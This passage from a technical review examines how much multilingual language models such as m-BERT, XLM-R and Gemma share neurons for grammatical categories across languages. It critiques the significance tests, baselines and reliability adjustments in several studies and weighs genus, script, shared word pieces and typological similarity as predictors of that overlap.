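| Polarity | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 8 / 7 |
| Possession | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7 / 6 |

Altogether, about 14% of comparisons were significant in m-BERT, 30% in XLM-R-base and 42% in XLM-R-large. Number and part of speech accounted for most of the significant comparisons. In the other 12 categories combined, about 14% of comparisons were significant in XLM-R-large, compared with 23% in XLM-R-base.

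Two languages can share neurons for a category even when their overlap is non-significant. Suppose they share ten neurons for number in m-BERT. This is three times the chance level, and random lists would share that many less than once in a thousand attempts. The pair would still count as non-significant because the threshold is corrected for testing 666 pairs. The 0.40 for number in m-BERT is therefore the proportion of pairs with very strong evidence of overlap, and the proportion with some real overlap could be much higher.

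Comparing the proportions between categories is also misleading. In XLM-R-base, the comparison category has a higher proportion than number, but its pairs needed fewer shared neurons to pass. The categories also cover different languages. Seven of the eight languages in the animacy data are Slavic, so 21 of its 28 pairs are between close relatives, whereas the data for number include 37 languages from several families. In the smallest categories, a single pair can change the proportion substantially, since the 0.33 for polarity is one pair out of three.

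The fairest comparison between models is of m-BERT and XLM-R-base, which have the same number of neurons and the same language pairs. XLM-R-base has the higher proportion in every category except possession, where both have zero. XLM-R-large is harder to compare with them because it is wider, which makes the same overlap less likely to arise by chance. An overlap of ten neurons for number can be significant in XLM-R-large but not in XLM-R-base, so some of the increase from 0.51 to 0.74 may come from the easier threshold. The easier threshold cannot explain the fall for gender from 0.32 to 0.19, because it would raise the proportion.

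Raw percentages have the same problem, since an overlap of 20% is 3.1 times the chance level in the smaller models and 4.1 times in XLM-R-large. One way to adjust for this is to subtract chance overlap and divide by the largest possible excess over chance:

$$\text{adjusted overlap} = \frac{\text{overlap} - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

This score is 0 at the chance level and 1 when the lists are identical. An overlap of 20% gives a score of 0.14 in the smaller models and 0.16 in XLM-R-large.

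### Categories with many values

Stańczak and colleagues suggest that overlap is low for categories such as case partly because these categories have many values. Most languages in the study distinguish only singular and plural, but Finnish has about 15 cases and German has four. Two languages can differ in more ways when a category has more values. A list of 50 neurons for Finnish case also has to cover distinctions that German does not make with case endings alone, such as the one between "into the house" and "out of the house".

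To test this, they examined whether languages with more values in a category had a lower average overlap with other languages. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. These are the results for five of the nine categories they tested:

| Category | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | −0.34 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Mood | −0.11 | −0.29 | −0.27 |
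| Gender | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Number | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Person | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Most of the correlations are negative, as Stańczak and colleagues expected. They name number and person as the main exceptions, but these exceptions may not mean much. Even if we treat every language as an independent observation, a correlation would need to reach about 0.33 to be significant for the 37 languages with number, and about 0.4 for the 24 with person. There is also little variation to measure, because most languages have two numbers (singular and plural) and three persons.

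The negative correlations are also weak, and only those for case in the two XLM-R models are near the level needed for significance. All of them concern differences between languages within one category, so they are indirect evidence about why number overlaps more than case. Part of speech is a clear counterexample to a simple rule that more values mean less overlap. It has many values, including noun, verb, adjective and adverb, yet 70% of its pairs overlapped significantly in XLM-R-large.

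Noise could also explain the negative correlations. If a treebank's examples are divided among 15 cases instead of four, each case has fewer examples, and the probe may select neurons less reliably. If the neuron lists for two languages are unreliable, they will overlap little even if the model represents case the same way in both.

### Neurons that rank highly for many categories

The random-list test assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, which is probably unrealistic. Some neurons may have unusually large or variable activations, or may carry general information, such as word frequency, that helps predict many categories. These neurons could appear on both the Russian and English lists without being specifically related to grammatical number.

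This could have a large effect. Suppose the probes always selected neurons from the same pool of 250, but chose at random within it. Two lists of 50 would then share an average of $50 \times 50/250 = 10$ neurons, or 20%, which is the average overlap that Stańczak and colleagues found. A significant result therefore shows that the two selections are related, but not that the model has a shared representation of number. Antverg and Belinkov found that lists for different categories also overlap in XLM-R, which gives some reason to think this happens in practice. Stańczak and colleagues do not report a control for it.

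As a control, researchers could randomly reassign "singular" and "plural" among the words in each language, train new probes and compare the resulting lists of neurons. Since the labels no longer mean anything, any overlap above chance must come from neurons that the method tends to select regardless of the category.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran a control of this kind on seven generative models. For each of 67 English grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of neurons, across all layers, whose activations differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For the control, they took only the grammatical sentences and arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical. The neurons selected using these labels on two separate sets of sentences overlapped by 1.03%, close to the 1% expected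 by chance. Unusually active neurons therefore do not produce overlap by themselves in these models. This result may not apply to the probes used on m-BERT and XLM-R, which select neurons differently.

Scrambling also misses neurons that carry real information about many categories, because random labels remove that information. Comparing different categories can reveal these neurons. For example, if Russian number shares ten neurons with English number but also nine with English tense, hardly any of the overlap is specific to number.

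The difference between these two baselines can be large. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that neurons for grammatical agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, overlapped by 6% to 8% with those for other kinds of grammatical phenomena. This is several times the chance level, so even these different phenomena would appear to share neurons when compared against random lists. The researchers also replaced nouns or verbs in sentences to change their meaning while keeping them grammatical. The neurons that responded to these changes overlapped by 13% with the agreement neurons, so even the 15% to 23% overlap between different types of agreement may partly reflect a general response to unusual sentences.

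Comparing categories can also be too strict. The English ending *-s* in *she walks* marks person, number and tense at once, and many Russian noun endings combine number with case. Sharing some neurons between such categories may be useful to a model. Subtracting all of this overlap would remove part of the shared grammar that researchers want to measure. Comparing several categories, including some that rarely occur together on the same word, is therefore better.

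### Untrained networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing interpretability results against networks with random weights. The title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon when the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. To apply this to neuron overlap, researchers would give m-BERT random weights, train the usual probes on its vectors, select 50 neurons for each language and measure the overlap. They would repeat this with new random weights. If $b$ of $B$ random networks have at least as much overlap as the trained model, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

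Nineteen random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.05 in a single test, but testing the overlap for number separately in each of the 666 language pairs would again require at least 13,319 networks, each with its own set of probes. This control is therefore more practical for testing a single figure, such as the average overlap for number across all pairs.

Running the same probes on untrained networks would mainly help to identify overlap that comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. Even an untrained network starts from the same vector for a word piece in every language that uses it. If English and German share some endings, the probes might select some of the same neurons for both. Overlap well above that of untrained networks would therefore be good evidence that training matters.

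A larger overlap than in an untrained network would not be evidence that the neurons are specific to a category, because neurons that are informative about many things may emerge only during training. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the special properties of individual positions come from the training algorithm. If so, an untrained network would lack them, and comparing it with a trained model would not reveal their contribution to the overlap. Researchers would still need to compare different categories.

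### How much overlap is possible

These controls help determine whether an overlap is higher than it should be. An overlap can also be too low, because the lists are unreliable. Even two lists for Russian would not match perfectly if they came from different sentences.

Researchers can estimate this limit by dividing the data for each language in half, selecting neurons separately from each half and measuring how much the two lists overlap. Suppose that the two Russian lists share 60% of their neurons, and so do the two English lists. An overlap of 20% between Russian and English is then a third of what one could expect from identical representations. If the two languages differ in reliability, a reasonable estimate of the ceiling is the geometric mean of their split-half overlaps:

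$$\text{relative overlap}(A,B) = \frac{\text{overlap}(A,B)}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the split-half overlaps for the two languages. The adjustment is approximate because lists from half the data are usually less reliable than lists from all of it, which tends to make the estimated ceiling too low and the relative overlap too high. Chance overlap also inflates both the numerator and the denominator, so researchers should subtract it from each before dividing.

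In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' experiments, split-half overlap ranged from 63% to 95% across the 67 English phenomena. In Gemma, a multilingual model from Google DeepMind, it averaged 83% for English, 82% for Chinese and 66% for Russian. The same raw overlap with English would therefore be closer to the maximum for Russian than for Chinese. The lower Russian average does not necessarily mean that Gemma represents Russian grammar less consistently, because the tests for the three languages cover different phenomena.

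The amount of data can greatly affect the measured overlap. Kryvosheieva and colleagues split a set of only 40 English sentence pairs in half and found less overlap between the two halves' neurons than between the full set's neurons and those from a much larger dataset. A language with a small treebank might likewise appear to share few neurons with any other only because the probe had too few examples to select them reliably.

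## Language genus as a predictor

Stańczak and colleagues found that languages in the same genus, such as Russian and Polish, tend to share more neurons for a grammatical category than languages from different genera, though their evidence is fairly informal. Later studies of whole languages, rather than single categories, also found that models represent related languages similarly. The reason is less clear, because related languages inherit vocabulary as well as grammar and often use the same script.

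### Overlap within and outside a genus

For XLM-R-base, Stańczak and colleagues plotted each language's average overlap with other languages in its genus and with languages outside it, separately for each category. The within-genus averages tended to be higher. The researchers also point to groups of related languages in their matrices of pairwise overlaps, but they print only one matrix per category, from a randomly chosen model, so a group that appears for gender in one model may be absent in the other two.

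These are visual comparisons. Stańczak and colleagues give no figures for the two averages and do not test whether they differ, so we cannot tell whether genus matters more for gender, say, than for number. Few genera in their sample have more than two or three languages:

| Genus | Languages | Pairs within the genus |
|---|---|---|
| Slavic | 10 | 45 |
| Romance, including Latin | 8 | 28 |
| Germanic | 6 | 15 |
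| Indic | 3 | 3 |
| Baltic, Finnic and Semitic | 2 each | 1 each |
| Nine other genera | 1 each | 0 |

Nine languages, including Greek, Turkish and Basque, cannot be compared with another member of their genus. For another six, the within-genus average is based on a single pair, such as Finnish and Estonian. Nearly half of the 94 within-genus pairs are Slavic. For gender, which fewer languages mark, 45 of the 71 pairs are Slavic. Some of the apparent effect of genus could therefore be specific to Slavic languages. Animacy is the most extreme case, because each Slavic language's average overlap with languages outside its genus is just its overlap with Basque.

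### Recovering a family tree

Rakshit and colleagues asked whether models' representations of whole languages match the Indo-European family tree. They compared 38 languages, mostly Slavic, Indic, Romance and Germanic, in 12 models from five families (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, mT5 and Pythia). For each language, they used 7,500 sentences of web text.

Their method describes each language by where its word pieces fall in the model's vector space. At each layer, they chose random directions as reference points, three times as many as the vector has dimensions. They gave each word piece a set of weights that sum to one, with more weight on the directions closest to its vector. Averaging these weights over all the text in a language gives a probability distribution for that language. They then measured how much two languages' distributions, $P$ and $Q$, differ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

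$$D_{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Rakshit and colleagues averaged it across layers, then built a tree by repeatedly joining the two closest languages or groups.

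The reference tree came from a 2023 statistical study by Heggarty and colleagues, who used judgements about which words for 170 concepts are cognates to estimate when Indo-European languages separated. Rakshit and colleagues compared the trees in three ways. The cophenetic correlation measures whether pairs that join early in one tree also join early in the other. The path kernel measures whether languages sit within the same sequence of larger groups. The subtree kernel is stricter and counts only groups with exactly the same members and internal structure.

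XLM-R's tree put the Germanic, Romance and Indic languages in separate groups. The two Baltic languages split what would otherwise have been a single Slavic group, separating Slovenian from Serbian. This is a fairly small error because Baltic is usually considered the closest relative of Slavic. More strangely, XLM-R, m-BERT and the smallest Pythia model all paired Greek with Welsh, although the two languages have little vocabulary in common. Rakshit and colleagues have no explanation for this pairing.

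Models that matched the reference tree better also tended to score higher on XNLI, which tests whether a model can identify if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across eight models, XNLI accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the cophenetic correlation and 0.79 with the path kernel. Its correlation with the subtree kernel was only 0.38 and not significant. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that getting the broad groups right matters more than getting each language's nearest neighbours right. But eight models is a small sample, and multilingual training may explain both the closer tree match and the higher XNLI scores. m-BERT and XLM-R matched the tree better than their mainly English counterparts on all three measures, and multilingual training should also improve XNLI scores.

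None of these results measures a grammatical category. The distributions pool every word piece in the text, so they reflect vocabulary, spelling and topic as well as grammar. The reference tree is also based on cognates, so a model could match it by giving similar representations to languages with similar words. The Pythia models give some reason to suspect this, because their trees began to resemble the reference tree by training step 100 of 143,000, when a model has probably learned much more about which word pieces are common than about case or tense.

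Other ways of measuring whole-language similarity also recover families. In 2020, Rama and colleagues compared m-BERT's vectors for translations of the same basic concepts and obtained groups that corresponded well to known language families, according to *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026). In *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026), Zhao, Gu and colleagues used a translation model, M2M-100, to translate the same English sentences into 81 languages. For each language, they recorded how the model distributed its attention over the English words. They defined the distance between two languages as the amount of change needed to turn one distribution into the other.

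Zhao, Gu and colleagues found that Romance and Slavic languages formed close groups, but Finnish and Estonian were closer to their unrelated neighbours Lithuanian and Latvian than to Hungarian, which is in their own family. Tamil and Malayalam, two Dravidian languages of southern India, grouped with the Indic languages. The researchers suspect that vocabulary shared through contact explains these similarities between unrelated languages, and that their measure is particularly sensitive to such vocabulary.

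### Neurons specific to a language

Studies of large generative models often look for neurons that respond mainly to one language or a few. A common method is language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, researchers measure $P_\ell$, how often it activates on text in language $\ell$, then calculate:

$$p_\ell = \frac{P_\ell}{\sum_m P_m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

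A neuron that activates equally often in each of 21 languages scores 3.04, while one that activates only in Danish and Swedish, and equally often in both, scores 0.69. Researchers keep the neurons with the lowest scores and assign each to the languages that activate it most.

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 21 languages in four models. Among the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores in Llama-3.1-8B, Danish and Swedish shared 290, and Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250. The Danish-Swedish overlap is roughly 70% of each language's list, although the percentages in the paper's text differ slightly from those implied by its neuron counts.

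These overlaps are far above chance, even after accounting for every list coming from the same 1% of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so the lists draw on about 4,600. Two lists as long as the Danish and Swedish ones, picked at random from those 4,600, would share about 40 neurons.

Several other studies also report more overlap within language families. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found this in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* by switching neurons off to see how much they matter. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same for 12 languages in several models. In SeaLLMs3, a model for Southeast Asian languages, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports strong overlap between Indonesian and Malay and some between Haitian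 Creole and French. But Chinese and Japanese also overlapped, as did Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which have no close relationship to one another.

The pattern is weaker between more distant relatives. In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) selected the most frequently active neurons for 15 languages in LLaMA 3, then compared how often the shared ones activated in each language. Similarity was highest between Spanish and Portuguese, at 0.84. However, Arabic was slightly more similar to French (0.48) than to Hebrew (0.47), which is also a Semitic language.

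English is an even clearer exception. Its similarity to German, which is in the same genus, was 0.47, compared with 0.52 for French, 0.54 for Portuguese and 0.51 for Chinese. English has many words of French and Latin origin, which might explain the figures for French and Portuguese but not the one for Chinese. Xu and colleagues attribute such mismatches mainly to the mix of languages in the training data.

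These studies also measure overlap among language-specific neurons, rather than among neurons for a grammatical category. If a neuron encoded plural in all 21 languages in Gurgurov and colleagues' study, it would probably have a high LAPE score, and the method would discard it. LAPE overlap can therefore reveal neurons shared by a small group of languages, but by design it misses neurons for the most widely shared grammar.

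### Script

Gurgurov and colleagues found very little overlap between languages with Latin and non-Latin scripts, but their sample makes it hard to tell whether script is the cause. Of the seven languages with non-Latin scripts, only Russian and Arabic have another member of their genus in the sample (Polish and Maltese). The other five, Hindi, Chinese, Tibetan, Japanese and Korean, could have low overlap with other languages because the sample includes none of their close relatives.

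Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested the effect of script by changing it while keeping the language the same. They used software to convert sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters, then used LAPE to list the neurons selected for each version in Llama and Gemma models. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either list. The two versions of the same language usually scored below 0.3, which means that lists of equal length shared less than 46% of their neurons. The romanised text had almost no overlap with English either, so Latin script alone does not make a language resemble English.

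Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. Verma and colleagues found that many languages kept most of their language-specific neurons, and similarity often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese. These neurons seem to depend more on the written form of words than on how words combine into sentences.

The romanisation test uses automatic romanisation, which produces spellings that people rarely use, so a model may treat them as unusual text rather than as ordinary Hindi in another script. Verma and colleagues partly address this weakness by repeating the test on larger models that understand romanised text better, and they found the same separation. Serbian would be a more natural test because people write it in Cyrillic and Latin script almost equally often, as *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) notes.

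There is also evidence that models share representations across scripts. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) describes earlier findings that romanised words appear among a model's intermediate predictions when it translates languages with non-Latin scripts. LAPE could miss this kind of sharing because it selects language-specific neurons.

Measures of whole-language similarity suggest that script matters less than relatedness. Rakshit and colleagues found that models grouped Hindi and Urdu with the other Indic languages, even though their scripts differ. In an exploratory analysis, Arabic grouped with Hebrew, but Urdu and Persian did not group with them, although both use forms of the Arabic script. In Zhao, Gu and colleagues' data, Urdu was closer to Hindi (a distance of 1.27) than to Persian (1.49). Serbian, which is written in Cyrillic in their data, was closer to Latin-script Croatian (1.02)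 than to Cyrillic-script Russian (1.19).

Script still had some effect in both studies. Rakshit and colleagues found that Slavic languages written in Cyrillic formed a separate group from those written in Latin script. Zhao, Gu and colleagues expected Serbian to be closer to Slovenian than to Russian, because Serbian and Slovenian are both South Slavic, but the two distances were equal. They suggest this may be because Serbian and Slovenian differ in script.

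Even together, relatedness and a shared script do not guarantee similarity. Belarusian and Russian are both East Slavic and both use Cyrillic, yet the distance between them was 1.90, more than twice that between Czech and Slovak (0.91). Zhao, Gu and colleagues could not establish why, but they note that M2M-100's translations into Belarusian are not among its best.

### Shared word pieces

The Hindi–Urdu result shows that languages can be close in a model without sharing a script, but it does not isolate the effect of inherited grammar. Hindi and Urdu also share much of their spoken vocabulary, and their texts contain some of the same digits, punctuation marks and foreign names. Any of these could help a model align the two languages.

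In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) controlled which word pieces two languages shared. They paired English with six other languages and trained four small generative models on each pair, 24 in all, each with a different vocabulary. In the first vocabulary, the languages shared every word piece that occurred in both. In the second, they shared only the half with the most similar meanings across the two languages, and in the third, only the half with the least similar meanings. In the fourth, they shared nothing, so even a full stop was a different symbol in English and German. To prevent a piece from being shared, the researchers gave it a different identification number in each language, without changing the text or how the tokenizer split it.

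They then fine-tuned each model on English examples and tested it on XNLI in the other language. Guessing would give about 33%. The accuracies were:

| Second language | All shared | Similar meanings shared | Dissimilar meanings shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
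| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

German is the most informative case because it is the only language tested in the same genus as English. Transfer to German was much better than to Turkish or Chinese when all pieces were shared, but when none were shared, it fell almost to the level of guessing and was slightly worse than transfer to the other two. In these models, a close relationship to English did little to help transfer unless the languages shared some pieces.

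This seems to conflict with Pires and colleagues' finding that m-BERT transfers well between languages with almost no word pieces in common, but the two situations differ. Languages in different scripts still share some pieces in an ordinary vocabulary. In Kallini and colleagues' English–Chinese data, 71% of the pieces in running Chinese text also occurred somewhere in the English text, partly because each corpus contains fragments of the other language. m-BERT also learns many languages at once, so a third language can connect two that share few pieces. Kallini and colleagues' models were trained on only two languages and had only 85 million parameters outside the vocabulary, and larger models might align separate vocabularies better.

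Even without shared pieces, the models learned some correspondence between the languages. Kallini and colleagues compared the vectors of matching pieces in the two languages and found that those with similar meanings were closer together than those with different meanings. The difference was 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 to 2.5 when all pieces were shared. When only pieces with dissimilar meanings were shared, the result depended on the language. For Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, these pieces ended up closer together than pieces with similar meanings, apparently because they were shared. For Spanish and German, the two groups were about equally close. The researchers suggest that more closely related languages provide more contextual evidence to counteract misleading matches. That evidence could include similar vocabulary as well as similar grammar.

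Kallini and colleagues measured meaning and transfer, so it remains unclear how much shared word pieces contribute to neuron overlap for number or gender. Shared pieces could contribute directly, since related languages often inherit similar endings and a probe can use an ending to recognise a category. Experiments that intervene on grammatical representations find only weak clustering by family, so whole-language similarity may overstate how much related languages share grammatically.

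The data Stańczak and colleagues used would allow a more direct test. At least 24 of the 45 Slavic pairs combine a language in Cyrillic with one in Latin script. If these pairs overlap as much for gender as Slavic pairs with the same script, shared script and word pieces are unlikely to be the main reason for the within-genus advantage. The fairest comparisons would be within South Slavic, because script differences across the whole genus partly follow its older branches. For example, Croatian and Bulgarian (different scripts) could be compared with Croatian and Slovenian (both Latin).

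## Shared typological features as a predictor

Genus is a coarse measure because it ignores differences within a genus and treats all pairs of languages from different genera alike, however similar their grammars are. Databases of typological features allow finer comparisons, and studies that use them mostly find that languages with similar grammars share more neurons. But languages with similar grammars are often related, and the usual measures of similarity combine dozens of features, most of which have little to do with any single category, such as number or gender. For a given category, whether both languages mark it on their words may matter more than their overall similarity.

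### From grammatical features to a distance

WALS has a chapter for each typological feature, such as the order of object and verb, and gives each language one value from a short list. Littell and colleagues released lang2vec in 2017 to make WALS and similar databases easier to use in computational work. It converts each feature into yes-or-no questions and stores each language's answers as a vector of ones and zeros. Its syntactic features come from WALS, the database Syntactic Structures of the World's Languages, and Ethnologue, a catalogue of languages.

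Here is an example with four languages and five features. A postposition is like a preposition but follows its noun, as "ago" does in "two years ago".

| Feature | English | Finnish | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb before object | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Object before verb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepositions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Postpositions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjective before noun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

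Typological distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity of two such vectors, $a$ and $b$:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the number of features for which both languages have a 1. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the vector's number of ones. All four languages have three ones, so the bottom is always $\sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{3} = 3$. English and Finnish share two ones, which gives a similarity of 2/3 and a distance of 0.33. English and Hindi share only one, so their distance is 0.67. Hindi and Turkish have identical vectors, so their distance is 0. On these features, Hindi is much closer to Turkish, an unrelated language, than to English, which belongs to the same family.

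The result depends on how the database divides up the features. "Object before verb" and "postpositions" add no information here because each is the opposite of another row. Removing them lowers the distance between English and Hindi from 0.67 to 0.42. The full set of syntactic features in lang2vec includes many overlapping features for word order, so word order has a large influence on the distances. It may not have the same influence on how a model represents gender or case.

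### Missing values

Most of the possible values in WALS are missing because each chapter covers its own sample of languages. Haspelmath's chapter on plural nouns, for instance, covers 291 of the more than 2,600 languages in the atlas. Researchers can compare two languages using only the features recorded for both, but then each pair's score is based on a different set of features. They can instead leave out every language with gaps, but this favours large and well-studied languages.

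lang2vec offers another option, which is to predict the missing values from a language's nearest neighbours. It chooses these neighbours by combining descent, geographical distance and similarity in the known features. Suppose that no database recorded whether Belarusian has prepositions. Its nearest neighbours would probably include Russian, Ukrainian and Polish, which all have them, so lang2vec would fill in a 1 for Belarusian.

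That guess is correct, and such guesses are often good, but they build genus into a measure that is supposed to be separate from it. Two Slavic languages might agree on 80% of the features recorded for both. If 40% of one language's values are missing and the method fills them all with values that match the other's, the two will appear to agree on 88% ($0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 1$). If neuron overlap then rises with typological similarity, part of the rise may come from the assumption that relatives are alike. The bias is greatest for poorly documented languages, many of which also have little training text.

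### Correlations in the 43-language study

Stańczak and colleagues used lang2vec's syntactic features to test whether neuron overlap rises with typological similarity, separately for each category and model. They do not describe how they handled missing values. The correlations were mostly positive. They were highest for animacy and negative only for polarity, but the languages used for these two categories make both results uninformative.

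The animacy data cover only Basque and seven Slavic languages, so seven of the 28 pairs include Basque. Basque differs greatly from Slavic in structure, vocabulary and descent, so its pairs are likely to rank low on both similarity and overlap. If the Basque pairs took the lowest seven places in both rankings and similarity and overlap were unrelated among the Slavic pairs, the expected Spearman correlation would still be 0.56. Stańczak and colleagues seem to have correlated averages for each language instead of values for each pair, which would leave only eight data points. Basque alone would then produce an expected correlation of 0.33. They acknowledge the underlying problem, noting that the correlations depend strongly on whether a category is typical of one genus.

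For polarity, the data cover only Czech, Slovak and Turkish. With three data points and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, and half of the possible orderings give a negative value. The negative correlation is therefore no evidence against an effect of typology.

Categories like number and case are more useful because they cover many more languages. But most of these languages are Indo-European, and the researchers did not test whether typological similarity still predicted overlap between languages of different genera, or whether genus still predicted overlap when typological similarity was equal. The positive correlations could therefore come from similar grammar, common descent, or the surface resemblance between related languages.

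*A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations* (2023) studied 33 languages and 17 categories without probes. It used matrix factorisation, which expresses a large table of numbers as a product of simpler tables. Applying this jointly to the vectors of many languages allows direct comparison between them. The study found that how models encode a category depends on properties of the language. When the researchers clustered the languages by the results, the clusters resembled linguists' family trees. As in the 43-language study, either inherited grammar or descent more generally could explain the pattern.

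### Neurons that respond to agreement errors

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared typological similarity and neuron overlap across more languages, though for a single phenomenon, agreement in number between a subject and its verb. They selected neurons without a probe, using pairs of sentences that differ only in grammaticality, such as one with "the keys are" and one with "the keys is". For every neuron, they recorded the size of its activation at the end of each sentence, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. They then calculated Welch's t-statistic:

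$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_g - \bar{x}_u}{\sqrt{s_g^2/n_g + s_u^2/n_u}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_g$ and $\bar{x}_u$ are the neuron's average activation sizes for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, $s_g^2$ and $s_u^2$ are the variances, and $n_g$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of sentences. A neuron scores highly if the difference between the averages is large compared with the variation among sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the highest scores.

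The neurons on these lists react to agreement errors, whereas those that Stańczak and colleagues found by probing for number distinguish *dogs* from *dog*. The test also misses some neurons that seem highly relevant. A neuron with an activation of +3 in grammatical sentences and −3 in ungrammatical ones scores zero, because the two activations are equal in size.

In English, these lists are fairly consistent, with split-half overlaps of 63% to 95%. To test whether the models use these neurons, the researchers set the neurons' activations to zero. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the neurons using half of the sentences and tested the models on the other half. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when the same number of random neurons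 were set to zero.

The average hides large differences between the seven models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, by between about 4 and 6 in four other models, and by only 0.76 in DeepSeek. The advantage over random neurons also depends on how many neurons the researchers disabled and how they did it:

| Neurons disabled | Method | Drop with selected neurons | Drop with random neurons |
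|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | Set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | Set to the average | 7.88 | 5.82 |

For the last row, Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the neurons to the average activation of all neurons in the model on grammatical sentences. In five of the models, this average is so close to zero that the two methods are almost the same. The greater damage from random neurons must therefore come mainly from the other two, GPT2-XL and Gemma. Gemma is also the model they used to compare languages, and the evidence that its selected neurons have a special role may be weaker than the drop of 20.91 points suggests. These tests also cover only English, so they do not show that neurons shared by two languages affect agreement in both.

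### Agreement neurons across languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues first compared English with Russian and Chinese. On average, the neurons for agreement in English overlapped by 9.99% with those in Russian and 2.22% with those in Chinese, where chance overlap is 1%. Unreliable neuron lists cannot explain the lower overlap with Chinese, since split-half overlap was lower for Russian than for Chinese. After adjustment for chance and reliability, the relative overlap is about 12% for Russian and 1.5% for Chinese, although the split-half figures used for the adjustment include phenomena other than agreement.

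The researchers suggest that the overlap is higher with Russian than with Chinese because Russian syntax is more similar to English syntax. Another possible explanation is that the tests cover different kinds of agreement. The English and Russian tests both include agreement between verbs and their subjects. Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects, so the Chinese test instead covers pronouns and classifiers, the words that Chinese places between a number and a noun. A classifier has to suit the meaning of its noun, such as whether the noun refers to something long and thin.

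Kryvosheieva and colleagues examined more languages using MultiBLiMP, which has sentence pairs for subject–verb agreement in 90 languages. Overlap was highest between Czech and Serbo-Croatian, at 71.84%, while some pairs, including Tamil and Breton, shared no neurons. Gemma has 87,040 neurons when each position is counted separately at each of its 34 layers, so each list contains 870. Two random lists of this length would share about nine neurons, so an overlap of zero is surprisingly low. This may be because the lists for the two languages are concentrated in different layers. If the model used the same positions for both languages but a few layers apart, this measure would show no overlap.

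They then compared overlap with lang2vec similarity scores, using only the 57 languages with complete feature vectors, which should largely avoid the problem of filled-in values. These languages form 1,596 pairs. For ten of them, lang2vec listed the maximum similarity even though the vectors differed, probably because of an incomplete update, so the researchers excluded those pairs. In the remaining 1,586 pairs, overlap rose with syntactic similarity.

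Kryvosheieva and colleagues illustrate this rise with a scatter plot and a fitted line but give no correlation coefficient, slope or significance test, so the result shows the direction of the relationship but not its strength. They also did not control for descent, script, the amount of training text or the unreliability of lists based on few examples. Czech and Serbo-Croatian are both Slavic, and a group of such related pairs at the top right of the plot could produce a rising line by itself. Keeping only pairs from different families would be a simple check. Ploeger and colleagues found that many languages have their closest structural match outside their own family, so the remaining pairs should still vary in similarity.

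All 57 languages in this part of MultiBLiMP mark number agreement on verbs, so the presence or absence of agreement cannot explain the differences between pairs. If typology itself causes the rise, it must do so through other features, such as word order, or through the way each language marks agreement. Researchers need to include languages without agreement to study the effect of having it.

### Languages with and without verb agreement

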